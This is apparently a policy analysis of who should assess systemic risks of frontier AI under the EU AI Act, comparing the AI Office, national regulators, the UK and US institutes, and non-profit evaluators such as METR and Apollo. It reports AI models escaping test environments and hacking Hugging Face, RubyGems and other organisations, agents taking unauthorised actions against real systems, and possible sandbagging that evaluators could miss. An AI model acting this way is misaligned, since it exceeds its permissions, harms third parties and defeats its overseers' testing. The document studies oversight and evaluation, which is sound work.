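During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but in October the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

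*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore apparently not begun to evaluate either company's models under Article 92, and it has not announced an evaluation of any other company's models.

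If the cases open on that timetable, the Commission will have taken about as long as it did to open its first case under the DSA. The Office has clearly been willing to ask questions, but nobody outside it can yet tell whether it can test a leading model, which is the skill it would need most if it took over the assessment.

### Access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations only. The AI Office could not yet compel the company to let it test the model. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

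Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Virkkunen replied that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

This would matter if a similar model were on the EU market today. When access is voluntary, the developer can choose who tests the model, for how long and with what restrictions. The Commission can now set those conditions, give the developer a deadline, and fine it for refusing.

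The new powers might still not cover a model that a developer offered only to organisations outside Europe. The developer could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market, so the AI Act did not apply. Yet criminals who stole the model could still use it against a European hospital. To assess the model, the Commission would again depend on the developer's goodwill, or on help from a government that had access.

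### The Hugging Face break-in and models before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic later reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

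These models did harm while their developers were still testing them, but the AI Act is mainly a law about products. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu's article argues that these definitions together make it doubtful whether the duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents cover unreleased models.

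The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that the developer later sells in the EU, because once it is on the market, officials can ask whether the developer managed its risks properly from the beginning. It is much harder to defend for a model that the company only ever uses internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal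 research. If the Commission pursues that argument, the courts may eventually have to rule on it.

The uncertainty also affects which incidents the Office hears about. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) says that OpenAI notified the Office of the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports a complaint by the parliamentary negotiator Brando Benifei that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei may not have known about the notification.

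OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Soares describes such a report as mandatory. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more cautious, because the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

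Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest measures do not suit these cases, because it cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody has put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and is now using another. He wants regulators to clarify what else they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has solved the safety problem.

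Legislators could close the gap by applying the duties to development as well as release. Huxiu's article mentions an Illinois law that explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in such state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. In the EU, a clear rule covering internal use would do more to prevent incidents like these than moving the assessment of finished models to the AI Office.

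Assessment by a public body could create new chances for a model to escape. To find out how well a model can hack, an assessor usually has to switch off some safeguards and give the model realistic targets. OpenAI's models escaped during this kind of test. If the AI Office ran such tests, it would need test environments more secure than those of the leading developers, and someone else would have to check that security.

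### The Office's place inside the Commission

The Commission also wants Europe to develop and use more AI. According to a Commission document on the Austrian parliament's website, it has committed itself to an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act in line with its strategies for promoting AI. Some people in the Office work on both promoting AI and assessing its risks. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports work on model testing and on "innovation and adoption", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

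Trade also puts pressure on the Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU. Most developers of the leading models are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The following month, Reuters reported that the Commission had postponed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so trade policy seems to have affected the timing. A delay of a few days matters little in a competition case that has lasted for years, but it could matter a great deal if officials were deciding whether to stop a dangerous release.

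The Commission has also publicly defended its existing powers. In September 2026, after several chief executives of AI companies backed a slowdown, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission may now find it awkward to admit that the Office cannot test a certain model or that the law does not cover it. There is no public evidence that any of these interests has changed a decision by the Office, although the Office has made very few decisions so far.

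An independent EU agency could separate the technical findings from these interests. Like the EMA, it might publish an opinion and leave the final decision to the Commission. If the Commission let a model stay on the market against the agency's advice, the disagreement would be public, and the European Parliament could demand an explanation. The legal limits on delegating political choices would probably prevent the agency from having the final say.

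But a new agency would need its own law, premises and staff, and it would compete with the AI Office for the few people who can test such models. It would also be further from the officials who can impose a fine. Political independence would not stop it from coming to depend on the companies it oversees, as the FAA came to depend on Boeing. Benifei wants to strengthen the existing Office instead. He told Soares that the Commission must give it the "political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately".

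The scientific panel already provides some independent advice. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting about the loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Legislators could give its alerts more weight by requiring the Office either to evaluate the model concerned or to publish its reasons for not doing so within, say, 30 days. This would take only a small change to Article 92 and would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a model for political reasons. The panel would still not be fully independent, because the Commission appoints its members and can renew their two-year terms.

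## Giving the assessment to national regulators and institutes

National regulators supervise the products that companies build with general-purpose models, but they have no power over the models themselves. In 2026, legislators also moved supervision of some of those products to the AI Office. The strongest evidence that a state can test leading models comes from institutes outside the EU, which have no power to give developers orders.

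### What national regulators may do today

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model developers, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. Suppose a French company builds an agent on an OpenAI model and sells it to hospitals to manage their computer systems. If the agent starts switching off equipment, the French authority can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections, and impose penalties, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. But if the fault lies in the model, the authority cannot order OpenAI to fix it.

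The authority can involve the AI Office in several ways:

- **Asking for information.** If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days (*Article 75, EU AI Act*).
- **Evaluating a system together.** Some general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can be used directly for a high-risk purpose. *Recital 161* in the Act's preamble tells national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when they evaluate whether such a system complies.
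- **Asking the Commission to act.** An authority can request that the Commission use its powers over a model's developer, if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its own work.

These powers are a poor basis for assessing systemic risk. The 30-day rule covers only information that helps establish whether a high-risk system breaks the law, so the French authority could not use it to find out whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Article 88 also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a request for action. The French software company could itself complain about the model's developer, a route that artificialintelligenceact.eu lists alongside requests from authorities and alerts from the scientific panel.

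### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if its developer had also made the underlying model (Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the Office "exclusively competent" for such systems and extended the rule to companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the Office supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the new division of work has applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

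| Example | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large social network, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| A French company's hospital agent, built on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| A medical device that a model developer builds on its own model | National authority |
| Software for running a power grid, even if its maker also developed the model | National authority |

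The last two are exceptions that legislators made mainly where a specialised regulator already supervises the sector. Similar exceptions exist for some systems from banks, police forces and border authorities, and for systems used in the courts.

One incident can still involve two supervisors. If a hospital uses OpenAI's own chatbot in a way that harms patients, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's conduct and the national authority supervises the hospital's.

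A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it, giving well-founded reasons. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. In that time, a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would have released another one. National officials can also carry out inspections on the Office's behalf, and the Office can borrow experts from a national authority if that authority agrees.

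Legislators have therefore moved away from national assessment. National authorities now supervise fewer of the products that come from the developers of leading models, and these are often the products most likely to reveal something about those models.

### How ready the member states are

Each member state had to designate its authorities, including a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*): Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked the last three designations as awaiting final adoption.

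The situation has since improved somewhat. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reported that a German law that took effect on 29 July 2026 put the agency in charge. But a week later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor, a year after the deadline.

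CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger number and states that every member state has notified its authorities. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list. The law firm seems to have counted the bodies that already supervise products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, any of which may now contain AI. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Such bodies may know their products well, but few could test a general-purpose model.

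Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, and the preamble to the Omnibus gives the late creation of national authorities as one reason. Until these duties apply, even the authorities that already exist will get little practice in enforcing them.

Member states have also chosen very different arrangements:

- **Spain** created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. A draft bill described by CMS would make it responsible for most of the Act's prohibitions, several groups of high-risk systems and the transparency rules.
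- **France** separates testing from enforcement. INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI that the government launched in early 2025, brings together existing bodies such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. It has no regulatory powers. In September 2025, the government proposed dividing enforcement among existing authorities, but France had no entry on the Commission's list the following spring.
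- **Ireland** has divided enforcement among more than a dozen existing regulators. Its entry on the list is the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. National authorities should be independent and impartial, and a minister who also wants to attract technology companies is an awkward choice, although a contact point does not decide individual cases.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues compared designs of this kind in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024). They found that a new agency can attract specialists but may know too little about particular industries, while an existing regulator may focus too much on its own sector. They favoured a "competence center" inside an existing regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists would work together on specific cases. Germany chose an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, which Novelli and colleagues had warned might lack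 expertise in AI.

### Arguments for and against national assessment

National regulators know how people use AI in their sectors. Novelli and colleagues point out that banks have used machine learning for decades and that their supervisors have considerable experience testing such models. In the hospital example, a health regulator would know which systems a hospital can do without for an hour. Risk modelling needs this knowledge, which a model evaluation cannot supply.

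National regulators and institutes are also closer to the people affected. A nurse in Riga is more likely to complain to a Latvian office than to one in Brussels, and a Latvian authority is more likely to notice if a model's safeguards work less well in Latvian than in English.

With several assessors, one mistake or one government's political interests would also be less likely to determine the result. If each of three authorities overlooked a certain danger one time in five, all three would overlook it less than one time in a hundred, provided their mistakes were independent. But if all three read the same Model Report and ran the same tests, the second and third assessments would add very little.

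The main objection is duplication. Ten developers might need about 33 assessments a year. If each of the 27 member states did its own, the total would rise to almost 900, and each developer would have to answer 27 sets of questions about the same model.

The authorities would also reach different results, and the effect would depend heavily on how legislators combined them. Suppose each of 27 national authorities has a 5 per cent chance of judging a model wrongly, independently of the others. If every authority could block a release across the EU, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one would block a safe model. If approval by any one authority were enough for the whole EU, there would be the same chance that at least one would approve a dangerous model. Real authorities also differ in skill, and developers would soon learn which were the most lenient, so they could seek approval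 there instead of relying on a chance error.

EU law already has a way to resolve some disagreements about AI systems. If a national authority takes action against a system, the Commission or another member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether the action was justified. CMS hopes this will solve most problems but still expects conflicting interpretations in the first years. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) surveys national AI laws and bills since 2021 and raises a similar concern, that differences in enforcement now threaten the single market more than differences in national rules.

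### What happened with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since May 2018, has a system designed to avoid 27 separate investigations. In a cross-border case, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead. Authorities in other countries can object to its draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles any remaining disputes. Many large American technology companies have their main EU office in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

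For example, the Irish authority began investigating in December 2018 whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later, it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected. The Board ordered Ireland to reconsider the amount, and in September 2021 the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million.

The objections made the fine at least four and a half times as high, which supports the argument for several independent views. But the case took almost three years, long enough for an AI developer to release about nine major models. Most of that time passed before any other authority saw the draft, so the objections were not the main cause of the delay. New GDPR rules that apply from April 2027 will normally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, which is still long enough for about four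 releases.

National authorities can act much faster when they do not have to wait for a lead authority. In March 2023, OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so any national authority could act. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control over their data. In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users, and the Irish authority became the lead.

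OpenAI may have had ordinary business reasons for choosing Dublin, but companies can influence who supervises them by deciding where to put an office. This matters even if the regulator is not corrupt, because it may have too many cases or interpret the law more narrowly than its neighbours.

If legislators copied this system for AI models, they would have to create a body to settle disputes. The European Data Protection Board could not do it under current law because it has no role in enforcing the AI Act, as Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*. The AI Board only advises and coordinates.

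Data protection authorities would also have a lot to learn. Wiewiórowski heads the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI. In March 2026, the Supervisor was running a pilot partly to find out whether it had the technical capacity and staff for a full regulatory sandbox, in which organisations develop and test AI systems under supervision.

A lead authority would avoid most of the duplication. But because several leading American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have their European headquarters in Dublin, Ireland would assess most of the important models for the whole EU. It would need roughly the same specialists as the AI Office, and its economy depends far more on American technology companies than the EU economy as a whole does. If one body will assess most models, there is little reason for it to be a national one.

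### The UK AI Security Institute

State AI institutes could contribute by testing models without regulating them. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests what leading models can do, how well their safeguards resist attack and how much they help people with dangerous tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

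The institute tests hacking abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers can attack without endangering real ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these ranges, a small network with weak defences.

Such a result is evidence about only one step in the scenario of an attack on hospitals. Somebody would still have to estimate whether the model could break into a better-defended network and how likely a criminal group is to get hold of the model.

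The AI Office has not yet shown that it can run tests like this. But if the institute found that a developer had underestimated a danger, it could only tell ministers or the public, not stop a release.

The institute's other weakness is that it relies on developers to give it access to their models, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop doing so. The British government also has other interests in these companies. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their technology in public services, and the one with OpenAI also covered possible investment in the country. There is no evidence that this has affected the institute's results, but the institute has a reason to avoid conflict with developers because it depends on their goodwill.

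The institute has also had incidents like those that developers disclosed in the summer. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the institute reported in July 2026 that ten evaluation runs had included 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the department set up after President Biden issued an executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in June the department renamed the institute and gave it a new mission. The department relied on the agency's general powers,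 and no separate law defined CAISI's duties or required developers to cooperate.

In June 2025, the department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing AI. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its job also includes protecting American technology from foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

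That last task makes CAISI an awkward partner for the AI Office. Its technical results could be very useful, but the EU could hardly leave the assessment of American models to an organisation meant to resist European rules on them. The change of name and mission also shows how quickly a new government can redirect an institute that has no statute of its own.

CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. A European institute could test any open model in the same way, but most leading models are not open.

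### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The British arrangement is fairly typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. In these jurisdictions, 46 per cent of provisions on risk assessment give the duty to a public authority rather than the companies it regulates.

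Despite these provisions, governments have not taken the job of assessment away from developers. The UK alone accounts for a third of them. Most of the provisions concern things like national risk registers, coordination centres and general monitoring, and none requires an authority to assess a model specifically before its release. Only four jurisdictions have any binding law on risk assessment.

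The pattern for testing is similar. The study found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety provide for self-assessment, 30 allow independent third-party assessment, and some offer a choice between the two. Thirty place the duty on a national authority. These figures don't measure how much force or funding the provisions have, and the study leaves out national security, where some of the most serious government testing may take place.

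Some governments that have no power over developers instead set requirements for the AI they buy. Japan requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to meet testing requirements and to repeat verification after a major model update. Government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales have to check whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. A developer can avoid such rules by not selling to the government, but that may be expensive for a large company.

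Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's, the AI Office, can act on what it finds. The study concludes that the others mostly lack authority rather than capability. The EU may, for now, have the authority but lack the capability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations in October 2026. France's INESIA could run tests for the AI Office, since the Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Office could then demand the access that the British institute has to ask for, and France would not need new powers over developers.

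## Giving the assessment to non-profit organisations

Non-profit organisations already test many of the leading models. For example, METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such organisations could assess systemic risks at a developer's invitation or under a contract with the AI Office. Legislators could also give them their own legal mandate, which no non-profit evaluator of general-purpose models has in the EU today.

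| | Invited by the developer | Hired by the AI Office | Given a legal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, donors or both | The Commission | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory fee |
| Who grants access | The developer, on its own terms | The developer, if the Commission orders it to | The developer, because the law requires it |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, usually after redactions by the developer | The Commission | Whoever the law names |
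| Who decides what happens to the model | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes | The Commission | Still a public authority, because of EU case law |

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release and, as quoted by The Decoder, named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers. The second draft would have given evaluators "non-restrictive" access, which industry opposed. By the third draft, in March 2025, compulsory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure, according to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position paper from the think tank interface.

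Soder and Oueslati wanted to keep the requirement. They cite the developer's conflict of interest and point out that EU law requires independent assessment for many risky products, including syringes and boilers. They also argue that the requirement would help small companies that build software on other people's models. A carmaker can insist on certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept a large developer's model as it is. With independent test results, it would at least know what it was getting.

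Under one proposal, every developer would need an outside assessment unless it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The AI Office would accredit assessors, and public funding would help new ones start up.

Under the final rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks, with two exemptions. A developer does not need them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply with the Code, or if the developer cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. The second exemption is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers a reason not to look very hard. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking for evidence of the search, such as which organisations the developer contacted and when.

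Appendix 3.5 also covers less than the assessment Soder and Oueslati defended, which included a review of the developer's risk management. The appendix requires only model evaluations, so the developer would still do the risk modelling and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### How much evaluators can see

Under the Code, evaluators need adequate access. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), this can include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes down before answering), its internal activity, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in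 practice.

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it warned that its results were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites this case to argue that evaluators need to see a model's internal reasoning. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) likewise argues that examining a model's internals can uncover risks that its answers don't reveal.

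Even complete access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they are working against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incidents of summer 2026 support the argument.

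More access usually requires each side to trust the other with its secrets, such as the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. The non-profit auditing institute AVERI and Google tried a technical solution, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not read, while Google kept the weights. Special hardware attested to which software was running, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

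This method protects the test well, but AVERI still had to trust Google for some steps. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for Gemini. Keeping the questions secret from the developer does not by itself ensure that the public or the AI Office learns what the evaluator found.

### METR's work at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which goes much further than most external evaluations (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

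The first large result, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development, appeared on 5 November. Such a speed-up matters for systemic risk because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards against them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

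METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, this figure fell to 1.4. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement very uncertain.

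METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, in which Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

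The public statement was therefore literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it understated how close the company was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator who had only tested the models, as Appendix 3.5 requires, could not have noticed this.

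However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because publishing such details could increase the risk METR was studying. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know they are relying on its judgement.

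The AI Office does not have to rely on it to the same extent, because the Office can demand the missing evidence from Anthropic. If it did, the Office's officials could use METR's report to decide where to look. Providing that guidance may be the most useful thing an invited evaluator can do for a regulator.

Invited reviews can also change a company's own assessment. After reviewing the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. Because several companies invite METR, it can sometimes compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The comparison happened only because all four companies agreed to it.

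### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from the assessors' announcements and from OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

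| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
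| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |

METR and Transluce are non-profits, while Goodfire is a company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. OpenAI provides computing power and equipment but does not pay Transluce. It must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It keeps editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the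 OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal one. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee, which will receive the full report, but it could not warn the public in its published report.

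Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Many safety researchers were disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything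 of substance. This might deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. That access is still much better than what most evaluators had a year earlier, and no law required OpenAI to offer it.

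OpenAI also chooses the subjects. All four assessments concern alignment, safeguards or the monitoring of models, and none examines discrimination or effects on democracy. The concern that developers would decide which risks deserve attention applies more to the evaluators they invite than to the AI Office's contractors, who have to work on the subjects the Office specifies.

### Contractors of the AI Office

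In 2025 the AI Office prepared a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists its six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software for evaluating AI agents.

Contractors on the first five lots hold workshops on risk modelling, develop evaluation tools, write a standard procedure and reporting template, and monitor new risks. They could therefore supply a common format for comparing models, which developers' separate assessments lack.

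A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as the other members, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consortium's tasks over three years include writing threat scenarios, testing models and regularly briefing the Commission. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the fourth lot, where it will test models for harmful manipulation.

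SecureBio (2026) says its part will be to adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, develop new ones for scenarios that nobody covers yet, and compare models' results with those of human experts. The comparison is important for the risk estimate because a score of 60 per cent on a virology test is hard to interpret without knowing whether trained virologists score 30 or 90.

Contractors have a great advantage over invited evaluators because the Commission can order a developer to give access and can set the conditions, but these contractors have less freedom to speak about what they find. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must keep sensitive information confidential. Uuk criticised the draft rules for not requiring the Commission to publish any results, and the articles on evaluations in the adopted regulation do not require it either. If METR finds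 something worrying at Anthropic, it can publish its main conclusion, but an expert who found the same thing for the Commission might have to leave publication to officials.

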